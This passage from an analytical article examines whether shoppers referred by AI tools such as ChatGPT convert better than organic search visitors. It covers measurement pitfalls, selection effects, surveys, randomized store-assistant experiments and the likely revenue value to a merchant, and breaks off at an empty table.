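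Shopify acknowledged this about AI Overviews in the May post, where Risley called them the most widely used AI search product in the world and concluded that AI's real share of commerce is "almost certainly higher" than the referral data show. The 49% figure compares visitors from chatbots with visitors from a version of Google that already includes AI, so it can't show how AI-assisted shopping performs against shopping without AI.

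How Shopify counts visits from AI Mode is less clear. Its current technical reference has one label for "Google AI Mode and Gemini", so Shopify can count at least some AI Mode visits as AI referrals while Google Analytics counts the same visits as search. But Risley's list of AI tools in May included Gemini and not AI Mode, and the post told merchants to identify Gemini visits by Gemini's web address.

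The reference doesn't give a start date for the combined label. If Shopify moved AI Mode visits from search to AI between the first and second quarters, the relabelling could account for some of the rise in AI's lead from 49% to 80%.

### Apps, ads and agents

Clicks from phone apps are among the easiest to miss, since an app may not pass on a referrer. In Kaiser and Schulze's study, adding visits from ChatGPT's mobile app was one of the changes that made organic search's lead insignificant.

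If software misses more AI visits from phones than from computers, the computer share of AI traffic will look higher than it is. This might explain part of the high desktop share that Adobe found. It would also inflate AI's conversion rate, because people buy more readily on computers. Suppose half of all AI visits come from phones, and half of those phone visits lose their label. At Littledata's conversion rates for phones and computers, the recorded AI rate would be 1.67% and the true one 1.55%, an overstatement of about 8%. ChatGPT's tags should limit the problem as long as they also work in the app.

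Ads in ChatGPT appear below its answers, and advertisers choose the tags on their links, according to OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*. If the tag marks the click as paid, Google Analytics will usually put the visit in its Paid Other channel. If it doesn't, the visit will probably go in the AI Assistant channel with visits from unpaid recommendations, because the referrer is still ChatGPT. Risley's May post doesn't mention ads, so it is unclear whether Shopify's AI figures include visits from them.

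OpenAI's own reports use looser rules for crediting sales to ads. Advertisers can choose to count purchases made up to 30 days after a click, and purchases made within a day of seeing an ad without clicking it, according to OpenAI's *Measure Results*. If someone sees an ad for a desk on Monday, doesn't click it, and buys the desk on Tuesday after finding the store through Google, OpenAI can credit the sale to the ad while Google Analytics credits it to organic search. OpenAI's totals may also include estimates of sales that it couldn't match directly to an ad, according to OpenAI's *Conversion Measurement*. Sales figures from ChatGPT's ad reports are therefore a poor comparison for any of the referral data.

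Some visits don't come from people. OpenAI's automated checks of new ads open the advertiser's page with the tracking tags in place, and analytics software may record them as paid visits. AI agents that browse stores for a shopper cause a similar problem. If 1,000 people from AI tools place 30 orders, the conversion rate is 3%. Add 200 visits from agents that only compare prices, and the rate falls to 2.5%.

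Shopify labels each visit as human or bot, so it's possible to exclude bots, but the May post doesn't say whether Risley's team did. Even if they did, an agent that uses an ordinary browser may be hard to tell from a person.

A purchase inside a chat creates the opposite problem, an order without a visit. Tracking code in the shopper's browser misses the order, according to the trade blog eCommerce Fastlane's *Agentic Commerce Metrics That Actually Matter*, but Shopify still labels it with the AI tool it came from. These orders raise the cruder ratio of AI orders to AI visits, but they don't affect a conversion rate that measures the share of visits ending in a purchase.

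### How often ChatGPT users click at all

People who get an answer from ChatGPT rarely click through to another website. Shi, Gu and Zhu of Bocconi University in Milan measured this in *AI Search as an Information Intermediary*, using the browsing records of US households. They released the study in July 2026 and revised it in November.

The records come from a panel run by the measurement company Comscore and cover desktop computers from October 2024 to July 2025. Between 168,000 and 238,000 households were active each month. The researchers could see which pages a household opened, when, and from which referrer, but not what anyone typed.

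The researchers counted repeated openings of the same ChatGPT conversation as one session unless more than an hour passed between them. They then checked whether the household opened an outside website with ChatGPT as the referrer, and did the same for each Google search query.

| | ChatGPT | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | Session | Search query |
| Number observed | 409,133 | 61.7 million |
| Share with a recorded click to another website | 5.4% | 31.1% |
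| Households with no recorded click in ten months | 74.4% | 9.6% |

When Shi and colleagues accounted for differences between households and weeks, ChatGPT was still 29 percentage points behind, so the gap isn't simply due to different people using the two services. ChatGPT's monthly share rose during the study from about 2.6% to a peak of 6.7%, and may have kept rising as ChatGPT added shopping features.

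The 5.4% includes conversations that have nothing to do with shopping. Kaiser and Schulze cite research in which only 2.1% of conversations involved products that someone could buy. Shi and colleagues found that clicks were more common, at 9.5% of sessions, when people were mostly browsing brands' online stores just before and after using ChatGPT. The comparison also favors Google because many people type a company's name into it only to reach the company's website, so a click is almost certain.

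The researchers could not attribute visits that had no referrer, so they probably missed clicks on ChatGPT's untagged "More" links for most of the study.

Their totals also suggest a matching problem. They recorded 168,111 visits to outside websites from ChatGPT, but found clicks in only 5.4% of sessions, or about 22,000. That is nearly eight visits for every session with a click, compared with 1.6 for Google. Perhaps a few conversations led to a great many clicks. But the researchers may also have failed to match many clicks to a session, in which case the 5.4% is too low.

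The household figure is probably more reliable, because it doesn't require matching each click to a conversation. It implies that about a quarter of the households that used ChatGPT made all the recorded visits, around 12 each over ten months.

### What happens to Google searches

The study also followed 1,008 households as they began using ChatGPT regularly. Before that, they made about 35 searches a week on Google, Bing and Yahoo. In the first four weeks they made about nine more than expected, judging by households that took up ChatGPT later. After about five months, they made about 14 fewer, a drop of 39%.

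The early rise is consistent with people looking up ChatGPT's suggestions, including store names, on Google. But Shi and colleagues point out that a new need, such as a job search, could lead people to use both services more. Such needs could also affect the later drop, so the comparison doesn't prove that ChatGPT caused the drop.

A second comparison avoids part of this problem because OpenAI chose the timing. On 5 February 2025 it opened ChatGPT's web search to people without an account. The researchers compared 945 households that already used ChatGPT without an account with 429 that used Gemini instead. Searches on Google, Bing and Yahoo didn't change detectably overall, but they fell by 36% among the households that had searched least before.

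Visits from those search engines to brands' online stores fell by about 27% across the whole group. This is the most relevant result for retailers, but also one of the weakest. It was significant only at the 10% level, and another method gave a range of estimates that included zero. If the drop is real, ChatGPT changes organic search traffic even when nobody clicks on a ChatGPT link.

### Which way the errors push

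Missing labels make AI's role in shopping look smaller than it is. According to a Verge article that Shi and colleagues cite, OpenAI said in November 2026 that ChatGPT handled a fifth as many searches as Google. In Kaiser and Schulze's data, which end in mid-2025, Google's organic search sent stores about 200 times as many visits as ChatGPT. The two figures are more than a year apart, and few of those searches are about shopping, but counting clicks misses most ChatGPT use.

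The conversion rate has a different problem, which is that it's based only on people who click through from an AI tool, not everyone who asks one about a product. Suppose 1,000 people ask ChatGPT for a desk, 100 click through to a store and three of those buy. Three of the other 900 later find the same store through Google and buy there. The store's reports show three AI orders and a conversion rate of 3%. Six people bought after asking ChatGPT, twice as many as reported, but they are only 0.6% of those who asked.

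If the keenest shoppers are the ones who click, a merchant can learn little from a 3% conversion rate about the people who only read the answer. Organic search conversion rates also leave out people who never click. But clicking may screen out many more of the less interested shoppers on ChatGPT than on search, which could explain some of AI's lead.

AI-assisted shoppers who arrive through Google can raise or lower the conversion rate for organic search. The table starts with a hypothetical store where AI referrals convert at 3% and organic search visits at 2%, then shows the effect of adding 100 AI-assisted visits to the search total.

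| AI-assisted visits added to organic search | Organic orders ÷ visits | Organic rate | AI referrals' lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 ÷ 1,000 | 2.00% | 50% |
| 100 people look up a store ChatGPT recommended, and 5 buy | 25 ÷ 1,100 | 2.27% | 32% |
| 100 people click through from AI Overviews while reading about desks, and 1 buys | 21 ÷ 1,100 | 1.91% | 57% |

In the second row, buyers who came because of ChatGPT's recommendation are counted as search visitors, which makes ChatGPT look worse. Chatbots look better in the third row because Google's AI answers add people to organic search who aren't ready to buy, which lowers search's conversion rate.

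The comparison also depends on which searches move from Google to ChatGPT. If people ask ChatGPT their early questions and use Google mainly once they know what they want, organic search visitors will convert at a higher rate even though Google's results haven't improved. If the people who switch to ChatGPT are the ones ready to buy, that rate will fall.

When shoppers get a recommendation from an AI tool and then search for it, their effect on Shopify's 49% figure depends on where they land. Someone who searches for a store by name will usually land on its home page, and Shopify's comparison excludes that visit. Someone who searches for the exact desk that ChatGPT recommended will often land on the desk's product page, and a purchase there raises the conversion rate for organic search. AI visits that Shopify mislabels as direct aren't counted in that rate. Adobe compares AI referrals with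 all other traffic, so its baseline does include AI visits mislabelled as direct. If those visitors buy as readily as the labelled ones, Adobe's 2026 figures slightly understate AI's lead.

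## Whether AI tools create purchases or send people ready to buy

Shopify attributes the higher conversion rate of AI referrals to journey compression, meaning that shoppers do their research in an AI conversation before the visit. Shopify's May post says AI tools recommend specific products, so people land on pages that match what they asked for. It also says AI tools deliver "pre-qualified buyers", who have already compared their options when they click.

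Suppose ChatGPT finds a narrow desk for a shopper, who buys it. If the shopper would otherwise have given up looking, ChatGPT has created a purchase. If they would have bought a desk anyway, it may only have spared them some visits to other stores. The conversion rate rises in both cases, but total purchases rise only in the first.

Whether AI tools create purchases or send people ready to buy, their conversion lead should be larger for goods that take research. Shopify's later result for specification-led goods and Kaiser and Schulze's result for complex products therefore don't support one explanation over the other.

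It's also possible that AI tools don't change whether anyone buys, and that the shoppers they send were already more likely to buy.

### How selection alone could produce the lead

A selection effect is a difference between groups that comes from who is in them. Suppose every visitor to a store has either decided to buy or is only browsing. Decided shoppers buy 10% of the time and browsers 1%, whether they come from Google or ChatGPT. If 20% of search visitors and 35% of AI visitors have decided, the results are:

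| Per 1,000 visits | Organic search | AI referrals |
|---|---|---|
| Decided shoppers | 200 | 350 |
| Orders from decided shoppers | 20 | 35 |
| Browsers | 800 | 650 |
| Orders from browsers | 8 | 6.5 |
| Conversion rate | 2.8% | 4.15% |

AI referrals convert 48% better, almost the same as Shopify's 49%, although AI changed nobody's behaviour.

The store would record the same numbers if AI had a large effect, so conversion rates can't show how many purchases AI created. If only 20% of the AI visitors had decided to buy before the conversation, and it persuaded another 15%, then 13.5 of the 41.5 AI orders would exist only because of AI.

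Some evidence suggests that people who shop with AI were keener shoppers to begin with. They spend an average of $391 a month online, compared with $290 for people who use AI but not yet for shopping, according to IAB's *When AI Guides the Shopping Journey*. *Shopping with a Platform AI Assistant* (2026) found that adoption of the assistant on Ctrip, China's largest online travel platform, was strongest among people who already used Ctrip a lot.

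Differences in who the shoppers are can also lower the conversion rate of AI referrals, which seem to include more first-time customers than search does. Walmart gets new customers from ChatGPT at about twice the rate it does from search engines. PPC Land reported that Daniel Danker, who oversees design and product at Walmart, says this is partly because heavy ChatGPT users aren't typical Walmart customers.

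Shopify also says the conversion lead held steady through the first quarter while AI traffic grew. The lead then rose to about 80% in the next quarter. If it came mainly from a small group of enthusiastic early users, it should have shrunk as more ordinary shoppers joined them. Early adopters are therefore a less likely explanation, but new users may still click only on products they are seriously considering.

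### What shoppers say

In April 2026, the strategy firm L.E.K. Consulting surveyed 2,650 US consumers who had recently used AI to help them choose a purchase. It asked about one such purchase: "at what point was your decision about what to buy primarily made?" According to the firm's *Thanks to AI, Consumers Are Arriving at Brand and Retailer Sites*, 31% said they had largely decided before they reached a brand's or retailer's site, compared with 26% for a similar purchase two years earlier.

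The report's full title describes these consumers as "ready to buy", but 69% of them had not largely decided before their visit. The 26% figure relies on people remembering when they made up their minds two years ago, which is hard to remember for groceries. Everyone in the sample used AI, so the survey can't compare them with people who used only a search engine.

In the selection example, 84% of the orders from AI referrals came from people who had already decided (35 ÷ 41.5). L.E.K.'s 31% also covers services and everyday shopping, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. Still, the difference suggests that many AI users fall somewhere between the two groups, perhaps arriving with a shortlist.

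The increase in early decisions was largest for groceries, household essentials and pet care. People buying electronics were more likely to arrive still wanting to check prices and details. If journey compression explained the increase, it should have been larger for electronics, which take more research. Across all categories, 94% of AI users checked what the AI told them before buying, most often with a search engine.

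In October 2025, the IAB, a trade association for online advertising, and the research firm Talk Shoppe published a study in which 150 AI users recorded their screens and talked through more than 450 shopping sessions. A separate survey covered 600 US consumers, some of whom had not yet used AI for shopping.

After using AI, 95% of shoppers took further steps online before they felt confident about a purchase, and 78% went to a retailer or marketplace to check details, most often prices and deals. The IAB also reported that 77% felt more confident about deciding with AI's help.

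In 64% of the sessions, AI showed the shopper a product that was new to them. This is the strongest survey evidence for the claim about better matches. But shoppers can also find unfamiliar products through a Google search or by browsing in a shop, and the IAB did not observe a comparison group shopping without AI.

Salesforce, which sells commerce software and AI agents, surveyed 4,689 consumers in eight countries from 12 to 18 May 2026. In *Shopping's New First Step*, Salesforce executive Caila Schwartz says that by the time shoppers reach a store's site, "they've already formed an opinion", but this is her statement, not a survey result. The consumer results in the announcement cover where people discover products. Discovery through traditional search fell 15% between August 2025 and May 2026, while discovery through AI assistants, AI on social media and delivery apps together rose 38%,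 but neither figure shows whether anyone bought more.

Surveys can't settle whether AI tools create purchases or send people ready to buy, because shoppers don't know what they would have done without AI. Someone who says ChatGPT helped them choose a monitor may be right, but they might have bought the same one after an hour on Google.

### What shoppers do after an AI answer

Browsing records don't rely on people's memory. Michael Iannelli and Alan Ai of Scrunch AI, a marketing technology company, linked people's conversations with AI assistants to the web pages they opened afterwards. Their study, *Straight to the Product* (2026), covers twenty large retailers, with its main results from July to October 2026.

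The main analysis covered people who had not visited the store in the past week. For every 100 answers, these people had opened the page of the product the assistant later named 0.02 times in earlier weeks, and they opened it 2.07 times in the day after the answer.

To check that people weren't just opening popular products, the researchers paired each answer with a similar one that another person received about the same store. On days when shoppers opened a product page at that store, they viewed a product from their own answer 44% of the time and one from the other person's answer 1.5% of the time.

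AI answers therefore seem to influence which products people look at. Shoppers had mentioned only 8% of the matched products earlier in the conversation, so most weren't asking about something they had already picked out. But only about 2% of answers led to a visit to the named product within a day, and the people who do visit are probably the keenest to buy.

The visitors also browsed more, looking at two or more products in 31.4% of these visits, against 26.2% of their other visits to the same stores. People who had finished their research should have looked at fewer products. However, this comparison leaves out visits through an AI tool's link, and people who click the link may be closer to a decision. Most visits in the study came by other routes and would not count as AI referrals.

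Existing customers can easily distort such figures. *From Prompt to Purchase* (Iannelli and Ai, 2026), an earlier paper by the same researchers, found that visits to a brand's website rose after an assistant mentioned the brand. But visits had already been rising before the conversation, because assistants often mention products that people already use, as in "your Netflix download".

The researchers then looked only at recommendations to people who had not recently searched for the brand or visited its pages. Within a week, 7.2% of these people searched for the brand on Google, up from 2.9% in comparable earlier weeks. The share who visited its website rose from 3.1% to 5.5%. Searches and visits barely changed for competing brands that the assistant had not named. The recommendations probably brought brands some new visitors, though people may have become interested in a brand just before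 they asked the assistant. Neither study recorded purchases.

Talking to an AI tool can also change which product people choose without leading them to one that suits them better. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) reports a randomized online experiment in which chat assistants steered people towards sponsored products more effectively than prominent placement in search results did.

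### Experiments with assistants inside stores

Some retailers have tested AI assistants on their own websites by giving them to randomly chosen shoppers. These shoppers should be similar on average to those without the assistant, so a difference in purchases between the two groups is very likely due to the assistant.

*Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (Fang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) reports several such experiments at a large cross-border online retailer. In September and October 2023, the retailer ran one with 44,614 shoppers who had asked a question before buying. Two-thirds got an AI chatbot, and the rest got an automatic message saying customer service was unavailable.

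The chatbot raised the share of people who bought something from about 6.0% to 7.3%, an increase of 21.7%. Total spending rose 16.3%, while the amount each buyer spent did not change significantly. Some of the gain could have come from the "unavailable" message discouraging people from buying. In another test, shoppers who had an AI chatbot with human backup spent 11.5% more than those who had only human agents, but that result was significant only at the 10% level.

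Another experiment gave 1.8 million shoppers either the retailer's usual search or a version in which AI interpreted what they wanted. The AI version raised conversion by 1.2%, again with no significant change in spending per buyer. Return rates did not rise in either experiment. Two of the researchers consulted for the company during the project, and a third worked there.

*Selling in the Wild* (Tannenbaum, 2026) reports a more recent experiment with newer AI models. It tested Javo, an AI sales agent, on 100 websites, mostly online stores and travel businesses, between May and September 2026. The experiment randomly assigned 14.8 million visitors to Javo, to an agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5.2, to no agent or, on some sites, to human chat staff.

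| Experiment | Comparison group | Effect of AI on conversion | Effect on order value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, 2023 | Message saying no service was available | 21.7% higher | No significant change |
| AI-refined search, 2024 | The retailer's usual search | 1.2% higher | No significant change |
| Javo, 2026 | No agent | 8.0% higher | About 2% higher, by calculation |

The Javo figures count everyone who could have used the agent, including the 92% who never wrote to it. Revenue per visitor rose 10.0%, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.1% to 14.9%. The 2% in the table comes from dividing that rise by the rise in conversion (1.10 ÷ 1.08). It is a rough estimate because the conversion figure includes 15 service websites that the revenue figure leaves out.

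Benjamin Tannenbaum is the founder and chief executive of the company that runs Javo, and the study had no public registration or independent statistical review. One result is also hard to explain. Javo brought in 16.9% more revenue per visitor than the GPT-5.2 agent, although the two looked identical until a visitor wrote a message, which only 8% did. Those who wrote were 21.6% more likely to buy with Javo. For revenue across all visitors to differ by 16.9%, that 8% would have to account for about 78% of revenue, or place much larger orders when they used Javo.

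Taken at face value, the results also imply that the GPT-5.2 agent brought in about 6% less revenue than no agent (1.10 ÷ 1.169 = 0.94). The margins of error are wide enough that the agent may have had no effect. Either way, adding a capable chatbot to a store doesn't guarantee more sales.

### How far a store's assistant resembles ChatGPT

These experiments show that AI help can create purchases for a store, but they don't directly measure the effect of an AI referral. Someone who uses a store's assistant has already chosen the store. ChatGPT can look across many stores, so it has a better chance of finding a good match. It can also send the shopper to a competitor, in which case one store gains a sale that another loses.

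The 21.7% gain was also measured against no service, while a shopper without ChatGPT would probably use Google, so it is likely weak evidence about AI referrals. The search experiment is a closer comparison because both groups had a working search tool. But it tested only Arabic, Japanese and Polish, which the retailer's search had handled poorly, and it didn't involve a conversation.

Javo's makers trained it to sell, but a general assistant may advise someone to keep their old desk. That advice prevents a purchase, but it may also stop an unlikely buyer from visiting the store. That would raise the conversion rate of AI referrals while reducing sales.

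If better matches raised conversion among AI referrals as much as the agent did among Javo's visitors, other causes would still have to produce a lead of about 38% (1.49 ÷ 1.08). If the effect were as large as the 2023 chatbot's, they would have to produce about 22%. ChatGPT's real effect could be smaller or larger than both, but none of these experiments suggests that AI help alone raises conversion by half.

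The experiments also provide little evidence that AI makes orders larger, though Shopify's 14% figure might suggest that it does. Walmart says people who use its own assistant, Sparky, spend about 35% more per order than other shoppers, according to PPC Land. But that comparison wasn't randomized, and people with long shopping lists may simply be more likely to ask for help.

Tannenbaum also planned to compare Javo's effect on visitors from different sources, including AI tools. If visitors from ChatGPT have already done their research, a store's assistant should help them less than it helps visitors from search.

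### Purchases completed inside ChatGPT

If shoppers have made up their minds by the end of an AI conversation, many should be willing to pay without leaving it. Starting in November 2025, Walmart offered about 200,000 products through OpenAI's Instant Checkout, which let shoppers buy inside ChatGPT. Conversion was three times lower there than when shoppers clicked through to Walmart's website, according to Axios' *Retailers split on AI checkout options amid mixed results* (2026). Search Engine Land described the in-chat rate as one-third of the website rate.

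Danker's explanation was that Instant Checkout sold one item at a time. Shoppers feared "that they're going to receive five boxes" when they wanted everything in one, and they couldn't combine a purchase in ChatGPT with what was already in their Walmart cart. Walmart has since replaced this checkout with Sparky, which runs inside ChatGPT and shares a cart with Walmart's website and app.

Walmart's result suggests that visiting the store still matters to many people who find a product through AI. But it may reflect an awkward checkout more than whether shoppers had decided what to buy. Walmart also didn't randomly assign shoppers to buy in the chat or on its site. According to PPC Land, it compared products sold in the chat with products that required a click to its site, so the products themselves may have differed.

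Walmart may also have calculated the two rates using different groups of people. Suppose ChatGPT shows 1,000 people a product with a link to Walmart. If 100 click and six buy, the conversion rate among those who clicked is 6%. ChatGPT then shows another 1,000 people a product with a button to buy it in the chat, and 20 buy it. If Walmart divides by everyone who saw the button, the rate is 2%, even though more than three times as many people bought. The coverage doesn't explain how Walmart calculated either rate, so we can't tell from them which method sold more.

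### An experiment on AI referrals

An AI company could distinguish between these explanations by randomly showing half the people who ask for a product its usual AI recommendations and the other half an ordinary page of search results. It would then count everything each group bought over the next month, at any store, whether or not they had clicked a link.

The table shows what each explanation predicts for two groups of 1,000 shoppers, using invented numbers.

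| Explanation for the AI lead | Search group | AI group |
|---|---|---|
| Different people use AI tools | 1,500 visits, 30 buyers (2%) | 1,500 visits, 30 buyers (2%) |
| AI replaces visits that wouldn't have led to a sale | 1,500 visits, 30 buyers (2%) | 1,000 visits, 30 buyers (3%) |
| AI finds better matches | 1,500 visits, 30 buyers (2%) | 1,500 visits, 45 buyers (3%) |

In the first row, the lead disappears when shoppers are randomly assigned to use AI or not. The other two rows show the same 50% lead in conversion, but the number of buyers rises only in the last, so the test has to count buyers per shopper as well as per visit. Several explanations could be partly true, and the results would then fall between the rows.

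Iannelli and Ai propose a narrower test, in which an assistant names one of several suitable products at random. Combined with order data, this would show whether a recommendation shifts sales towards the named product. It couldn't show whether AI increases buying overall, because everyone in the test would get a recommendation.

Shopify could run a different experiment without an AI company's help. Among merchants who volunteer, it could remove a random half from Shopify Catalog for a month, then compare the two groups' total orders. Those totals would include orders from people who read a recommendation in ChatGPT and later reached the store through Google.

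The test would need many stores, because normal variation in sales could easily hide the effect. L.E.K. Consulting puts AI referrals at less than 0.5% of traffic to brand and retailer sites, so even if they convert 49% better than other visits, they would bring in less than 1% of orders. AI tools could also keep recommending the removed stores using information scraped from their websites, which would make the effect look smaller. And if shoppers bought from a listed store instead of a removed one, the gap between the two sets would widen even though nobody bought anything extra.

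## What the difference is worth to a merchant

A visit from an AI tool may bring in more money than a visit from search, but most stores get far fewer visits from AI tools. Finkelstein told investors in August that search accounts for "roughly 1/3 of all storefront sessions" on Shopify (*Q2 FY2026 · Earnings Call Transcript*, 2026). He did not give AI's share, saying only that the volume was "still small" compared with merchants' total sales.

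### AI's share of visits and orders

In other companies' data, AI tools send well under 1% of visits. Contentsquare, which sells website analytics software, found that they sent 0.2% of visits across many industries in the last quarter of 2025. By August 2026 the share was probably nearer 0.4%. Ecommerce Guide's *AI ecommerce statistics 2026* lists two estimates of that size, one from the web-traffic company Similarweb for retail sites and one from a follow-up by Kaiser and Schulze covering 1,898 websites. The follow-up understates AI's share by counting only unpaid visits from ChatGPT, but it also overstates the share by leaving out websites with ten or fewer ChatGPT purchases.

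ChatGPT sent 20.5 million visits to US e-commerce sites in the first quarter of 2026, 92.2% of all AI referrals, according to EMARKETER's *AI assistants are strong referral traffic drivers and paths to purchase*. Copilot sent about 45,000. If OpenAI changes how ChatGPT shows products, a merchant could gain or lose most of its AI visits within days.

Much higher figures for AI's share of traffic usually use a different denominator. Ecommerce Fastlane's *Why AI Commerce Statistics Contradict Each Other* gives the example of a Similarweb estimate that ChatGPT drove about 20% of Walmart's referral traffic in August 2025. Referral traffic includes only visits from links on other websites, excluding search, email, ads and people who go straight to the site. If referrals made up 2% of a store's visits, 20% of them would be 0.4% of the total.

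Shopify hasn't published AI's share of orders, but a rough estimate is possible. If AI tools send 0.4% of visits, and those visits convert 49% better than all others, they would produce about 0.6% of orders. With the 90% lead that Adobe measured in September, they would produce about 0.8%. Lawrence Hitches' *AI Search & Ecommerce Stats (2025)* similarly reports that AI traffic brought in less than 1% of revenue at nearly all of 100 Australian online brands between July 2024 and March 2026. One established retailer with millions in annual sales made $2,000 from ChatGPT in six months.

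### One month at an invented store

A hypothetical store gets 100,000 visits a month, including 33,000 from search and 1,000 from AI tools, a generous 1% share for AI. Its search visits convert at 2%, with an average order of $100. If Shopify's differences hold, its AI visits convert at 2.98% (49% higher), with an average order of $114 (14% higher).

| | Search | AI referrals |
|---|---|---|
| Visits | 33,000 | 1,000 |
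| Conversion rate | 2% | 2.98% |
| Orders | 660 | About 30 |
| Average order value | $100 | $114 |
| Revenue | $66,000 | About $3,400 |

If the AI visitors had bought at the same rate as search visitors and spent the same per order, they would have brought in $2,000. Their advantage is therefore worth about $1,400 a month, or 2% of what search brings in. At the 0.4% share, which means 400 AI visits instead of 1,000, it would be worth about $560.

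The number of visits matters more than the exact size of the conversion lead. Ecommerce Guide reports that Shopify put the lead at about 80% in the second quarter and 64% in the third. It also notes that Shopify words the measure differently each quarter. An 80% lead would raise the store's AI revenue to about $4,100.

The lead could also be much smaller across all landing pages. In Kaiser and Schulze's follow-up, which isn't limited to product pages, ChatGPT referrals converted about as well as organic search before ChatGPT introduced ads in February 2026. With no lead in conversion or order value, the store's figure returns to $2,000. All of these amounts are small compared with $66,000.

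Growth could change this, though not immediately. If AI visits tripled in a year and search visits grew 12%, as they did on Shopify in the second quarter, this store's AI revenue would rise by $6,800, to $10,200. Search would gain 3,960 visits and about $7,900, which is still a larger increase in revenue. In a second year at those rates, AI would add about $20,400 and search about $8,900. But AI traffic growth had slowed to 2.6-fold by the third quarter.

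### What an extra visitor is worth

The store earns an average of $3.40 from each AI visit. A merchant deciding whether to pay for more AI visits needs to know how much the added visits would be worth, which may differ from that average.

People who already click through from ChatGPT may be the ones most interested in what the store sells. If the merchant gets its products into more answers, some of the added visitors may only be curious, and others might have found the store anyway, through Google or by typing its address. The table shows what could happen if this store tripled its AI traffic by adding 2,000 visits.

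| The 2,000 extra visits | AI revenue | Search revenue | Change in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convert as well as the first 1,000, and all the buyers are new | $10,200 | $66,000 | +$6,800 |
| Convert at 1%, with $100 orders, and all the buyers are new | $5,400 | $66,000 | +$2,000 |
| Convert as well as the first 1,000, but half the buyers would have bought through search | $10,200 | $62,600 | +$3,400 |

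The store's reports show the same figures for AI referrals in the first and third rows, but the merchant gains only half as much in the third because search revenue falls by 5%. The merchant could easily mistake that fall for an ordinary bad month.

Finkelstein told analysts that "we are seeing incremental dollars flow through agentic", meaning sales that merchants wouldn't otherwise have made. The supporting argument was that search is still growing, with visits up 1.3-fold over two years. But search might have grown more without AI tools, say 1.4-fold, and part of the growth may come from merchants who joined Shopify during those two years. Rising search traffic makes it less likely that AI is simply replacing search, but it doesn't show how many AI buyers would have bought anyway.

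ChatGPT's ads offer some evidence of how well visitors convert when a merchant pays to attract them. Ecommerce Guide reports that on 102 US advertisers' websites, visits from the ads converted at 0.37%, 68% below the 1.17% for visits from paid Google search. In Kaiser and Schulze's 2025 study, unpaid ChatGPT visits converted only about 31% worse than paid search visits. The two comparisons cover different websites and years. Better product pages might also attract keener visitors than ads do, because those visitors would be following a recommendation. Still, the visitors a merchant pays to attract may not buy as readily as those who would come anyway.

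The cost has to come out of profit, not revenue. If the store keeps 30% of revenue after paying for the goods and delivery, it earns about $1.02 from an average AI visit. Spending $1,000 a month on rewriting product pages would then break even at about 980 extra visits a month, nearly double its current AI traffic. If the extra visitors convert at 1% and spend $100 an order, each visit earns 30 cents, and the store needs more than 3,300 a month.

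Giving AI tools basic access costs merchants almost nothing. Correcting a wrong price or adding a missing size also helps shoppers from every channel. These steps make sense even if AI never brings in more than 1% of orders.

### An experiment with pages rewritten for AI

Companies that sell "answer engine optimization", the practice of changing web pages so that AI tools link to them more, often advertise large increases in traffic. *Disentangling Answer Engine Optimization from Platform Growth* (Watanabe and Nakayashiki, 2026) tries to measure how much of such an increase comes from the changes and how much from ChatGPT's own growth.

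Both researchers work for Glasp, which runs a website where people highlight and share passages from the web. The site also has hundreds of thousands of pages that answer questions about YouTube videos. Starting in January 2026, the company made several changes to these pages:

- It merged duplicate addresses that led to the same content.
- It created pages that AI companies' bots had repeatedly requested but that didn't exist.
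- It rewrote titles as questions and put a two- or three-sentence answer at the top.
- It removed pages that attracted neither Google visitors nor AI bots.

Pages that already got a meaningful number of clicks from Google were exempt from rewriting. The rest of the site stayed as it was and served as the comparison group.

From January to May, monthly visits from ChatGPT grew 6.1-fold on the YouTube pages and 3.5-fold on the unchanged pages. A before-and-after comparison of the YouTube pages alone would therefore overstate the effect of the changes. Dividing 6.1 by 3.5 leaves an increase of about 1.75-fold.

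Starting the comparison in January affects these figures. January was a weak month for the unchanged pages, which had received more than twice as many ChatGPT visits the previous July. Their visits grew 3.5-fold from January to May but only 1.5-fold from July to May, so much of the growth since January was a recovery.

The researchers' main estimate uses 47 weeks of data rather than relying on a single starting month. For each week, they divided ChatGPT visits to the YouTube pages by ChatGPT visits to the other pages. If ChatGPT's growth doubles the visits to both groups, this ratio stays the same. The ratio was already rising about 2.7% a week before January, so they extended that trend and measured how far the ratio jumped above it. The jump was 1.82-fold, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.31 to 2.54. Other versions of the calculation gave results up to 2.27-fold.

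Watanabe and Nakayashiki call the result suggestive because a stricter test didn't confirm it. They repeated the calculation with false start dates in late 2025, before the changes began, and found that a jump as large as the real one would appear by chance about one time in six (p = 0.16). The largest jump at a false date was slightly bigger than the real one.

The numbers are harder to interpret because the site changed how it filtered out bots in mid-March. The share of ChatGPT visits that Google Analytics classed as "engaged" rose from 49% in January to 90% in May, with most of the increase coming around the time of that change. An engaged visit lasts more than ten seconds, includes a second page, or includes an action the site owner has marked as important.

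The filter covered both groups of pages, so its effect should largely cancel out in the ratio. But engagement rose more on the YouTube pages, perhaps because bots had made up more of their visits. If so, the filter would have removed a larger share of their visits and made the 1.82 too low. That might be why the estimate for engaged visits alone was 2.27.

A merchant who starts filtering out bots could likewise see the AI conversion rate jump with no extra sales.

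For a shop, the larger problem is that the study counted visits rather than purchases. People read Glasp's pages for free, and someone can spend ten seconds on a page without wanting to buy anything. The study also covered only one website, almost all of its AI traffic came from ChatGPT, and the company did not choose the pages at random. The estimate combines the effects of all the changes, including the new pages, so it can't show whether rewriting a title or adding a summary helps on its own.

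Google clicks to the YouTube pages fell about 25%, compared with about 20% for the whole site, so those pages got about 6% fewer clicks than they would have if they had followed the sitewide decline. The researchers regard the drop as in line with that decline, and it may well be. But a 6% loss of search revenue would cost the invented store about $4,000 a month, while doubling its AI traffic would bring in only $3,400. A merchant who rewrites pages for AI should therefore watch search revenue at least as closely as AI revenue.

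### How a merchant can check its own store

Since May 2026, Shopify merchants have been able to track how AI channels perform in a section of their account. To repeat Shopify's comparison, a merchant would take visits that began on a product page and divide orders by visits, separately for AI referrals and organic search, over the same dates. The merchant would then do the same for all landing pages. Separate figures for computers and phones, and for new and returning customers, would show whether any lead for AI referrals comes from the mix of visitors.

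Most stores will need a long time to tell whether their AI referrals convert better than search visitors. If search converts at 2% and AI referrals really convert at 3%, a store needs roughly 1,700 AI visits for a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference. The table shows how long it takes to get that many visits when AI tools send 0.4% of a store's traffic.

| Store's visits per month | AI visits per month | Time to reach 1,700 |
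|---|---|---|
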